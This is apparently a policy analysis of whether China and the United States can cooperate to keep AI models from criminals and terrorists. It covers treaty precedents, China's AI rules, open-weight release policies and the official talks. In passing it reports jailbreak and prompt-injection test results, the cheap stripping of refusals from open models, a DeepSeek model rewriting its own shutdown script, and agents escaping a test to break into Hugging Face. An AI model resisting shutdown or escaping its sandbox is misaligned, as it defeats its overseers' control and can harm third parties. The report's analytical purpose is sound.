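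The more exposed country loses 85 units in that case but would lose only 23.5 if both guarded, so it would be much better off even after compensating the other for joining. A transfer worth 4 units would be enough. Caparrós and Finus reach the same conclusion about epidemics, that equal countries only have to coordinate but unequal ones also need transfers. The transfer could be testing tools or technical help. China might prefer chips, but Singer thinks the United States should reject any deal that trades chips for safety commitments.

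Nobody has measured which of the two countries is more exposed. American companies are attractive targets for extortion, and China's internet is more closed to outsiders. The language barrier used to protect Chinese companies, as it did Japanese ones, but that protection is probably weakening. None of these differences would stop a contagious pathogen, so unequal exposure is a better objection to an agreement on hacking than to one on biological threats.

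Other suppliers are a bigger problem. Assume again that harm is equal and the cost is 15, but that a third country offers an unguarded model good enough for 70 of the 100 attackers. AI still helps those 70 even if China and the United States both guard. Joining then saves a country only 10 units, half the difference between 90 and 70. That is less than the cost, so the agreement collapses. The agreement is worth having only if the third supplier can serve fewer than 60 attackers.

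Even if China and the United States both guard their models, malicious actors can get AI without a third country's help. They can use open models that people have already downloaded, which no agreement can retrieve. Hackers often use older open models, so these are evidently good enough for a lot of ordinary crime. Joint safeguards would do little to stop that, but they could do much more to keep malicious actors from gaining abilities that no freely available model has yet. The argument for a shared security interest is therefore stronger for the next generation of models than for the present one.

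### Would a government mind if its rival were attacked?

The example so far has assumed that each government cares only about harm to itself, but a hostile one might welcome harm to its rival. Suppose it counts each unit of harm to its rival as a gain of *w* units for itself. Joining saves it 40 units but also spares the rival 40, so joining is worth 40(1 − *w*). The burden of guarding is 15 units, so it will still guard unless *w* is above 0.625. If attackers hit both countries equally, a government has to be very spiteful before it prefers to leave its models open.

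A government needs much less spite to tolerate attackers who spare its own country. DarkSide, the gang that shut down Colonial Pipeline, wrote its ransomware to check a computer's language settings and leave Russian machines alone. China has faced a similar accusation. In 2025 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, said that Beijing had cracked down on the South-East Asian scam centres that targeted Chinese victims, and that the criminals had responded by turning to Americans.

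A government may neglect threats to foreigners without being hostile to them. Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, argues that a host country tends to do too little about terrorists who mostly attack visitors, because it ignores the benefit to other countries of stopping them. His example is the Greek group 17 November, which by his count carried out 146 attacks and killed 22 people before the first arrests, which came in 2002 after a bomb went off by accident. The example is imperfect because the dead included Greeks, among them a member of parliament.

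All these cases concern policing, where a government can choose whom to pursue. Safeguards on a model are harder to apply selectively. A model that will write ransomware for use in Ohio will generally also write it for use in Henan, so a government that leaves such a model unguarded puts its own hospitals at risk. The objection is therefore stronger against proposals for joint investigations than against proposals for common safeguards.

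### Defence at home

If good security practice would have stopped nearly all of the AI-assisted attacks that Britain saw in autumn 2026, a government might do better to spend its money on improving security, which it could do without having to trust or negotiate with anyone.

One drawback of defensive measures is that they can divert attacks to less protected targets, according to *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023), a review of the research. Sandler illustrates this with a simple game between two countries. Defending itself gains a country 6 but lowers both countries' payoffs by 4, because the defender has to pay for the defence and the other country receives the diverted attacks. A country that defends alone comes out 2 ahead, while its neighbour loses 4. Both countries therefore defend, and each ends up 2 worse off than if neither had.

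Sandler contrasts this with attacking the terrorists themselves, which in the same game takes 6 from the payoff of the country that attacks and adds 4 to the payoff of each country, so each waits for the other to act. Guarding a model is closer to attacking terrorists, because it weakens attackers wherever they strike. Countries left to themselves will probably do too much defence that diverts attacks and too little guarding.

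However, much defence against hacking helps both countries rather than simply diverting attacks. When a company repairs a flaw in widely used software, customers in both can install the repair. Defence at home also works against attackers who already have a copy of an old model. For cyberattacks, it should probably come first, with guarding models as a way to gain time for it. Biology is different, because a country cannot protect its population against a new pathogen in a week, and an outbreak that begins abroad can reach it anyway.

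Sandler also warns that partial cooperation can be worse than none. If two countries tell each other whom the terrorists plan to attack but don't coordinate their defences, each can use the warning to divert the attack to the other. The danger seems smaller when the warning concerns a flaw in software they both use.

### What carries over from nuclear weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union once did something close to what Chan and Zheng propose. In August 1967, during the Vietnam War, they submitted identical drafts of what became the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was meant to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) credits the treaty with uniting powers to keep fissile material from terrorists and suggests that states could find similar common ground on AI.

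That account gives the treaty too much credit, since its text does not mention terrorists. Zheng more accurately says that the treaty was aimed mainly at states and that decades of practice turned it into an indirect restraint on non-state actors. Governments tightly controlled the critical materials, accepted legal duties to supervise the companies and people under their jurisdiction, and came to agree that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable.

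The agreement on what is unacceptable could carry over to AI fairly well, at least for biological weapons. The duty to supervise companies could too, especially since so few of them make frontier models. Control of materials carries over badly. The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that a bomb takes about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can weigh and notice is missing. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. Michael O'Hanlon, an American participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, adds that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that make nuclear arms control easier, and that governments have never agreed on how to verify the Biological Weapons Convention.

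Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends "compute security", which means ensuring that AI chips go to legitimate users. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so chip controls do more to stop a criminal group from training a frontier model, which it could hardly afford anyway, than from running one. The United States also uses these controls to try to slow China down, so Beijing is unlikely to see a chip-tracking scheme as aimed only at terrorists.

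*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals that, because software is hard to verify, would limit only specific, well-defined capabilities. Help with making a pathogen might be one such capability, but help with finding software flaws would be much harder to define because defenders ask for it every day.

The treaty also preserved the lead that the United States and the Soviet Union had over most other countries, though it had little effect on the balance of power between the two. China, which had tested a bomb in 1964, denounced the treaty as discriminatory and did not join until 1992.

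### Resolution 1540

A closer precedent is the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540*, which deals directly with non-state actors. The Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, two months after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. The resolution forbids states to support non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws against these actors, account for and protect dangerous materials, and control their borders and exports. They can ask for help in meeting these requirements.

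In *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, a British statement to the UN Security Council in March 2026, Jennifer MacNaughtan called the resolution the only universal, legally binding instrument of its kind. China also backs the resolution, which its Ministry of Foreign Affairs credits with a significant role in keeping weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors.

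The resolution already covers some misuse of AI, because every state must prohibit non-state actors from making biological weapons, whatever tools they use. Beatrice Nicolini's *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* argues that the resolution does not account for intangible AI technology with both civilian and military uses. That seems a little too strong. The resolution's definition of "related materials" includes technology on a state's national control list, and a state could list a model that designs pathogens, though nothing obliges it to. The resolution also does not cover cyberattacks, the kind of AI misuse for which there is the most evidence.

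The record of compliance is mixed. By August 2025, 185 of the UN's 193 members had submitted a first report on what they were doing to comply, according to the UN's account of a Council meeting that month. But the UN disarmament office's newsletter *1540er Issue #4* (2026) reports that only six of the 11 members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have export control laws, 22 years after the resolution required them. The resolution also has not kept chemical weapons from all non-state actors. UN-backed investigators concluded that Islamic State used mustard gas in Syria in 2015.

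Companies do much of the screening. The newsletter describes how the delivery firm DHL checks its shipments, customers and suppliers against sanctions lists. AI companies could similarly screen customers of their most dangerous services, though nobody can screen the people who download a model.

Rivalry has hindered cooperation even on this issue, where no state sides with the terrorists. At the August 2025 meeting, the American delegate accused China of blocking the year's work programme by spreading false claims about how export controls affect trade. The Chinese delegate denied this. The United States also accused Russia of keeping the committee's experts away from training events. In March 2026 the committee had no chair and only six of its nine experts, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). That month China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that AI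 could help people acquire such weapons and needed global governance. In the same speech he objected to the abuse of export controls, as reported in Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026).

AI would probably make these quarrels worse. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article on applying the resolution to AI, explains that officials cannot easily define which AI products to control or verify how a buyer uses them, so they have to judge the buyer. Their attention may then shift from non-state actors to states, which would make it hard to maintain Zheng's claim that the issue has little to do with relative power.

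### From two countries to everyone

None of this yet gives China a role in global AI governance, because the two governments could guard their models in parallel or sign a bilateral deal without involving other countries or joining a wider arrangement. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose only a modest exchange of technical practices that excludes open-source policy. That would be easier to agree on, but it would leave out the models that attackers can most easily use. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) instead describes open-weight models as an unusually promising subject for cooperation between the two governments.

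Zheng considers cooperation between China and the United States necessary but far from sufficient. Each country has reason to adopt cheap safeguards by itself, so cooperation is not necessary for those. But Zheng is right that cooperation is far from sufficient, because attackers can turn to other suppliers. Zheng proposes that the two countries agree on red lines and then take them to regional forums and the UN, whose scientific panel and Global Dialogue could take up the misuse of AI by non-state actors.

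Resolution 1540 took roughly that route. The five permanent members of the Security Council negotiated the text among themselves before the rest of the UN had much say, and the United States dropped a reference to intercepting ships because China objected. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* records that the adoption was not easy and that more than a third of UN members joined an open debate a week beforehand. The Council's 15 members then adopted rules that bound all 191 UN members. This process was quick, but it did not give countries the equal share in decisions that China calls for.

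The number of countries that have to take part depends on the measure. Common safeguards on AI models have to be adopted by the countries whose models are good enough to replace a guarded one, and for now there are few of these. Singer notes that other protections, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, have to be worldwide. Police work against gangs that move from country to country also has to be worldwide. Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, similarly says that open-source biological AI tools pose risks to all states.

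The security argument therefore gives other governments a reason to exchange some technical information with Beijing and to want obligations that cover Chinese models, but not to let China help decide how Europe regulates copyright or hiring software.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with sovereign equality. It includes China because China makes powerful models, so a country that makes none, such as Zambia, has a much weaker claim to help write the safeguards, however badly a misused model might hurt it. China itself objected in the 1960s when two stronger powers drafted the rules for everyone else.

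## China's controls at home and its open-weight models

If China gains from keeping AI away from attackers, it should already be adopting the less burdensome safeguards, because those are worth having whatever the United States does. Chinese experts say that it does gain. In an essay for Xiao and colleagues, Xiao Qian worries that small groups or even individuals could acquire biological capabilities once limited to advanced state laboratories, and writes that neither China nor the United States would benefit. China also has more binding rules on AI than the American federal government. But most of them govern what chatbots may tell people inside China, and they barely restrict the model files that people everywhere can download.

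### What the law requires

The main binding text is still the July 2023 rules on generative AI. Before a company offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion, which in practice means nearly any chatbot, it must assess the service's security and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. After launch, it must remove illegal content and retrain the model so that the problem doesn't recur. It must also warn, restrict or cut off users who break the law, for example by using the chatbot to write ransomware, and report them.

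A technical document of February 2024, which later became a national standard, lists the 31 risks that the assessment covers, in five categories. A provider writes at least 2,000 test questions, draws at least 1,000 at random, and passes if at least 90% of the model's answers are acceptable. Eight of the risks are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, damaging the national image or promoting terrorism. The rest concern discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, the rights of individuals, and inaccuracy in sensitive fields such as medicine. The 31 risks do not include helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer. Providers are also asked, in one sentence, to watch for malware and for biological and chemical weapons, but the document sets no test or pass mark for this.

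The 2023 rules also exempt anyone who does not offer a service to the public in mainland China. A company that only posts its model weights on a foreign download site is therefore probably exempt. If it also runs a chatbot in China, the regulator assesses the chatbot.

China added several binding rules in 2026, but none clearly closes this gap. A revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January, has an article on AI that calls for risk prevention and security supervision. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains that the article creates no detailed duties but gives regulators a basis for writing some. A general AI law was on the legislature's work plan in 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared.

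The ethics-review rules of April 2026 come closer to addressing misuse. An earlier draft, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, would require organisations that build AI models to set up or hire a review committee to confirm that their technology does not endanger human lives or undermine the Party-led social order. The same committee could therefore review both pathogen risks and political ones. How strictly it treats either will depend partly on standards for risk assessment and review procedures. Two state institutes plan to write these standards, according to AI Safety China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

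Courts may not fill the gap either. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that the Supreme People's Court considers a provider of generative AI software liable only if it was at fault, though the official commentary adds that developers of more autonomous systems owe more care. If a hacker stripped the safeguards from a downloaded model and used it to harm someone, the victim would probably struggle to prove that the developer was at fault.

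Enforcement has concentrated on content too. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the year's tougher enforcement to rules on labelling AI-generated content and new sector-specific rules. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the regulator punished two apps, Jianying and Jimeng AI, over labels. By contrast, California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

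China could use its existing controls for other purposes, as the title of Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) suggests. A regulator that can hold back a chatbot for its politics could also hold one back for being too good at hacking. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, July 2026) reported that the authorities had begun building a safety benchmark for AI models, but the problems it was meant to address included data leaks and hallucinations, which are mostly everyday defects.

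### The AI Safety Governance Framework

China's official guidance gives far more attention to weapons and hackers than its law does. The standards committee TC260 and the national computer emergency centre, both under the CAC, released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025, with contributions from Alibaba and Huawei, among others. It covers nearly 30 risks. One is that "extremist groups and terrorists" could use AI systems that retrieve documents to acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Another is that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights.

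The proposed remedies are uneven. On open models, the framework recommends only more assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others built on it, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. On weapons, it recommends keeping sensitive data out of training. This suits open models because someone who downloads a model can remove a filter but cannot easily restore knowledge that the model never had. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models without texts on dangerous biology, then tried to teach them the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, but they could still use the material when it was supplied in a prompt, as a search tool would supply it. The measure therefore does little about the retrieval that worries the Chinese drafters. It is also little help against hacking, because writing and repairing good software requires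 a lot of knowledge about how software fails.

The framework is not binding, but it may lead to binding rules. The first edition appeared in September 2024. Within four months TC260 had drafted a plan for technical standards to carry it out, and some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by the following autumn. Framework 2.0 grades AI systems by how intelligent they are, what people use them for and how widely. Ten days after Framework 2.0 was released, TC260 began recruiting organisations to write a formal grading standard. A draft standard now has five levels, from "low" to "extraordinarily major", according to China Briefing.

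Sheehan and Singer think Framework 2.0 is mostly for domestic readers. Its publishers released an English translation, but they launched the framework during China's cybersecurity week and not at the UN General Assembly a week later. The audience matters for judging sincerity, because a document written to impress foreigners would commit China to less. Sheehan and Singer also expect control of political content to remain the priority, and think China still gives more weight to development than to risk. Mills reports that the CAC published a version 3.0 in September 2026 that extends to AI agents and open-source models.

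### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It began in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it to a group of internationally connected experts who had warned about catastrophic risks for years. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science; and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet.

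CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions. The most important is Tsinghua University, which provides the coalition's address and telephone number. Other members are the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry. One of these bodies has little to do with AI safety, and Singer and colleagues suspect it may be there to represent the interests of industrial development.

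CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and advises the government, whereas the British and American institutes are government bodies that test models. As of mid-2025, it showed few signs of starting to test models itself. Several of its members run tests, but the quality of those tests is sometimes unclear. The association's leaders say they have the government's support. Singer and colleagues find this credible, although the exact relationship is unclear, and think the government's main motive is probably to take part in international discussions.

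CnAISDA is therefore weak evidence that China is acting on the danger. It does remove one practical obstacle to inviting China into the international network of institutes, because there is now a Chinese body to invite. But the network's main work is joint testing, and CnAISDA has little of its own to contribute to that because it does no testing.

### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests

The best-known Chinese tests of extreme risks come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute and a member of the association. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, published in July 2025, tested Chinese and American models for seven dangers: hacking, help with biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. For each danger, the laboratory used a "yellow line" as an early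 warning and a "red line" for unacceptable risks.

No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled research. Most models crossed the yellow line for manipulation, and some reasoning models crossed it for deception and self-replication. For biological and chemical weapons, the laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed it. Anthropic had said much the same about its own Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. According to Singer, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has said that the laboratory's results resembled his company's. Clark has no obvious reason to flatter a Chinese competitor, though Anthropic benefits if others take seriously the risks it warns about.

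The laboratory also develops models, so it has some interest in reassuring results, but the finding on weapons was not reassuring. The age of the tests is a bigger limitation, because the models of late 2026 are much better at hacking than those of mid-2025. The laboratory also cannot stop a company from releasing a model that fails.

Its work has still had some influence. The laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, have published a second version of their framework, and DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 refers to the red lines in it, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). About a week before the policy appeared, Concordia reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's guardrails in place and 40% without them. This is a malfunction, not misuse, but the gap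 between the two rates suggests how much protection is lost when someone downloads a model and the guardrails stay on the developer's servers.

### Foreign tests of Chinese safeguards

America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique to get round the models' refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were also on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

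CAISI was not a neutral tester, since it is part of the Commerce Department and has the job of advancing American leadership in AI. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Using a well-known jailbreak may also have favoured American companies, if they had already trained their models against it. Even so, bias alone seems unlikely to explain a gap between 94% and 8%.

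Testers with less at stake have found similar weaknesses. SaferAI, a non-profit, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on tasks in offensive hacking and risky biology, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's safeguards as mixed, but found that they allowed help with developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. In *Security Stress Test*, the research organisation FAR.AI found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request made directly, but that even unskilled attackers could nearly always get round the refusals.

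In July 2026 the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the two most reliable completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target, while the best models did so 20 times on average.

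These figures exaggerate what the models could do to a real company, because the network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in. They also understate how useful Kimi K3 might be to a criminal compared with its American rivals. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which an ordinary customer cannot do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so a criminal may well get more out of it than out of a stronger model that refuses.

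Chinese developers train some restraint into their models. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. China's rules require companies to test for political content but not for hacking, which could explain why they seem to have worked harder on controlling political content. Chinese companies may also have smaller safety teams, or less computing power to spare for safety training.

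### Why developers cannot recall a model

If someone finds a new way round the safeguards of a closed model, the company that runs it can fix them for every customer the same day. It can also close the accounts of people who misuse the model. A company that has published a model's weights can do neither for the copies that other people run. The refusals it trained into the model remain in the published weights, but others can remove them cheaply. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed nearly all the refusals from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. A developer can publish a safer version later, but nobody has to install it, and deleting the original from a download site doesn't affect copies already downloaded. A licence can forbid misuse, but it deters only people whom the developer could find and sue.

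A determined user can remove even political censorship, Beijing's main priority, from an open-weight model. In February 2025, within weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1, the American company Perplexity retrained it to answer questions that China censors and published the result as R1 1776. A criminal group can likewise retrain a model to stop refusing harmful requests.

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the people behind the autumn's attacks were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The open models need not be Chinese, but many of the best ones are. Britain's AI Security Institute chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro as candidates for the open-weight model most capable of hacking. If every model were closed, attackers could still buy resold access, but they would depend on accounts that a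 company can find and shut.

### The case for open models

Defenders use open models too. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patient records or details of its security flaws to another company. In 2026, agents running on closed models from the American company OpenAI escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face fought them off with the help of open-weight models.

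It is uncertain how much the best open models add to the danger. In August 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models close to the state of the art in hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells access to closed models, so it would benefit from limits on open ones. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat, and points to Kimi K3's failure to gain full control of any target. But Kimi K3's results are weak evidence about GLM-5.3, the newer model Brockman was writing about.

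American policy favours open models too. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration credited them with "geostrategic value" and promised them a supportive environment. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that, as of July 2026, the United States had no restrictions on publishing weights. Congress has become worried about Chinese models in particular. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes their release as a deliberate strategy to make the world depend on China, and compares it with the spread of cheap Huawei equipment. Only the last of the report's five findings is mainly about the models' own security risks, and its first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative. If the United States follows that advice, there will be more powerful open models for attackers to download.

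A Chinese official reading that report could reasonably conclude that Washington objects more to the success of these models than to their misuse. MacCarthy and Schonander expect China to see any pressure to close them as a backdoor attempt to restrain its AI industry. American chip controls make the problem worse. According to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026), Chinese start-ups publish their models partly because they have too few chips to serve many customers while also training the next model. People who download the weights supply their own chips. Open release also attracts investors and talent, and it puts pressure on American companies' prices.

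### Companies that hold back

In the second half of 2026, Chinese developers began to limit their own releases. On 14 August Z.ai announced that it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company planned to test and strengthen the model's safeguards in that time. Two weeks is long enough to find some serious problems, but anyone who downloads the weights could still remove the improved safeguards.

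MiniMax went further in December with its M4 model. The company said M4 had broken published encryption schemes that nobody was known to have broken before, and had found ways to attack MiniMax's own systems. Ma Jingjing (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reports for the state-run Global Times that MiniMax left some abilities out of the public version and will offer them only to selected research institutions in China. Anthropic made a similar choice with Mythos. Each company has let some defenders use its most dangerous tools but has excluded defenders in the rival country.

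The most detailed commitment is the policy DeepSeek published on 3 December. It covers hacking, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control. In each of these four fields, DeepSeek will compare every new model with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones. DeepSeek can release a model weaker than the best open one (level L1) under standard procedures. A model that matches or beats the best open model but not the leading closed ones (L2) needs extra analysis, measures to reduce the risk and an ethics committee's approval. If a model reaches the level of the leading closed models in any field (L3), DeepSeek will publish the weights only if its analysis finds a safety margin below the red lines.

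DeepSeek will also test every model it plans to publish with its server filters turned off, which is much closer to how a criminal would use the model. The test would be even more realistic if DeepSeek first trained the model to stop refusing requests.

Under the policy, whether a model counts as L1 depends on what other companies have already published. If the best open model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability, a DeepSeek model that scores 70 would need a full review. If a less careful rival then publishes a model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model becomes L1 and the company can release it under standard procedures. This makes sense for a single company, because withholding a model protects nobody if a more capable one is already freely available. But if every company followed the same rule, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them, which is an argument for a common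 limit.

People outside DeepSeek will be able to check little of its policy, which uses expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and, according to ChinaTechNews, does not promise to publish the company's full analysis of safety margins. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, product and other teams, with outside experts invited when necessary. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will keep such promises strictly when safety conflicts with profit. The policy will first be seriously tested when DeepSeek has a model that reaches L3 and a rival is about to publish a similar one.

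### Whether Beijing will impose limits

Webster notes that the Chinese government could stop companies from publishing weights. It allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials presumably did not consider them an unacceptable risk. Webster doubts the common prediction that Beijing will act once open models help dissidents, because the authorities already watch the platforms dissidents would need to reach people, and the most capable models can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to prompt restrictions. The attacks of autumn 2026 and the abilities that MiniMax describes have probably brought restrictions closer.

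In his Shanghai speech in July, Xi called for open source and openness, but also for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. AI agents raise a similar tension. Lizzi Lee, in DigiChina, expects China to regulate them more strictly while deploying them faster. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen 2026), a July article in the South China Morning Post, quoted analysts who thought the rules on open weights might be about to change.

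In July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The Commerce Ministry led the talks, which covered both open and closed models, according to *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). The limits might apply only to future models, or never take effect.

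The officials said they wanted to protect Chinese technology. They also discussed treating the theft or leaking of AI technology as a national security offence. No one can publish weights for Chinese users only, so a ban on exporting the best models would in effect end their open release. Foreign criminals would then lose the next generation of free Chinese models, and so would foreign hospitals and security firms. A limit adopted to protect Chinese technology would last only as long as China had a lead or a secret worth protecting.

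### Whether release limits belong in the talks

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, thinks the official dialogue between the American and Chinese governments should aim for safety agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development somewhat and impose "modest constraints" on American abilities. Paul Triolo wants the two governments to use the dialogue to define red lines on hacking, biosecurity and use by non-state actors.

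MacCarthy and Schonander, who quote both, consider this premature. They propose an exchange of practices in which neither side's safeguards would depend on what the other does. Limits on releases might come up once the two governments trust each other more. MacCarthy and Schonander would let the talks cover ways to make open models more secure, an unsolved technical problem, but they reject any bargain in which China restricts its open models in return for better chips.

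They are probably right about the order, because each side would give up enough by withholding weights that it would want to check on the other. Publication is easy to verify, since anyone can see whether a model is available to download. But outsiders would find it much harder to agree on whether a model was too dangerous to publish, or to find out whether somebody had secretly passed the weights on.

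Leaving limits out of the talks has a drawback, but China could still adopt them without a treaty. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai have all accepted, without any American concession, that some models call for more caution before release. Beijing could turn their practice into a rule for its own reasons, and would find that easier if Washington had not just demanded it.

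## The official US–China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

Between May 2024 and November 2026, Chinese and American officials held two formal sessions on AI, and their presidents discussed it at four or more summits. These meetings produced no rules for companies, such as limits on releasing models. Both governments have confirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and have agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a direct line for reporting AI incidents. Nearly all other reported outcomes, including the plan to keep powerful models from non-state actors, are based on only one side's account.

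### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The governments of Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on AI after a summit near San Francisco in November 2023, as Chinese state television (央视新闻) recounts in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). The first session took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side of the talks, which included senior officials working on AI safety and critical technologies. China put diplomats from its foreign ministry's department for North America in charge, whose main job was managing relations with the United States. The science ministry, the internet regulator and two other agencies supported them. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a Geopolitechs newsletter post on the history of the talks, suggests that Beijing saw the dialogue largely as a way to steady the whole relationship,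 much as it had used earlier talks on climate.

The Americans also complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, probably meaning surveillance and disinformation. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. They wanted the United Nations to have the central role in making rules for AI, which the Americans did not endorse.

Afterwards the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The talks produced no joint statement or project, which Geopolitechs reasonably considers unsurprising for a first meeting between rivals. The two governments later agreed to hold a second session, but it had not taken place when Biden left office in January 2025.

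Biden and Xi made a little more progress in November 2024, when they met for the last time, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Lima. The White House announced that they had affirmed the need to maintain human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had said this together. Chinese state television reported the same commitment, along with a promise to develop military uses of AI prudently and responsibly.

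The Lima statement is the firmest result of the period because both governments published it and their versions match. It is narrow, though, covering the decision to launch nuclear weapons but not the software used to warn a president of incoming missiles. A president with ten minutes to respond to a false alarm from an AI system would still count as being in control. Neither government gave up anything it was known to want or offered the other a way to verify compliance.

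### Busan and Beijing

After Donald Trump returned to office, his administration showed little interest in reviving the Geneva dialogue, and negotiations that touched on AI were mostly about chips. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. According to China's account of the meeting, Xi named AI, telecom fraud and infectious diseases among the promising fields for cooperation. No agreement on AI followed, and Chinese state television's chronology of the AI talks lists nothing between the Lima meeting and 2026.

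By the time Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials in both countries. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that American officials worried criminals or terrorists could use it to disrupt markets and the financial system. The Treasury had been working with the 11 largest American banks to fix the flaws such a model could find. This helps explain why it was the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who announced what the two countries would do about AI.

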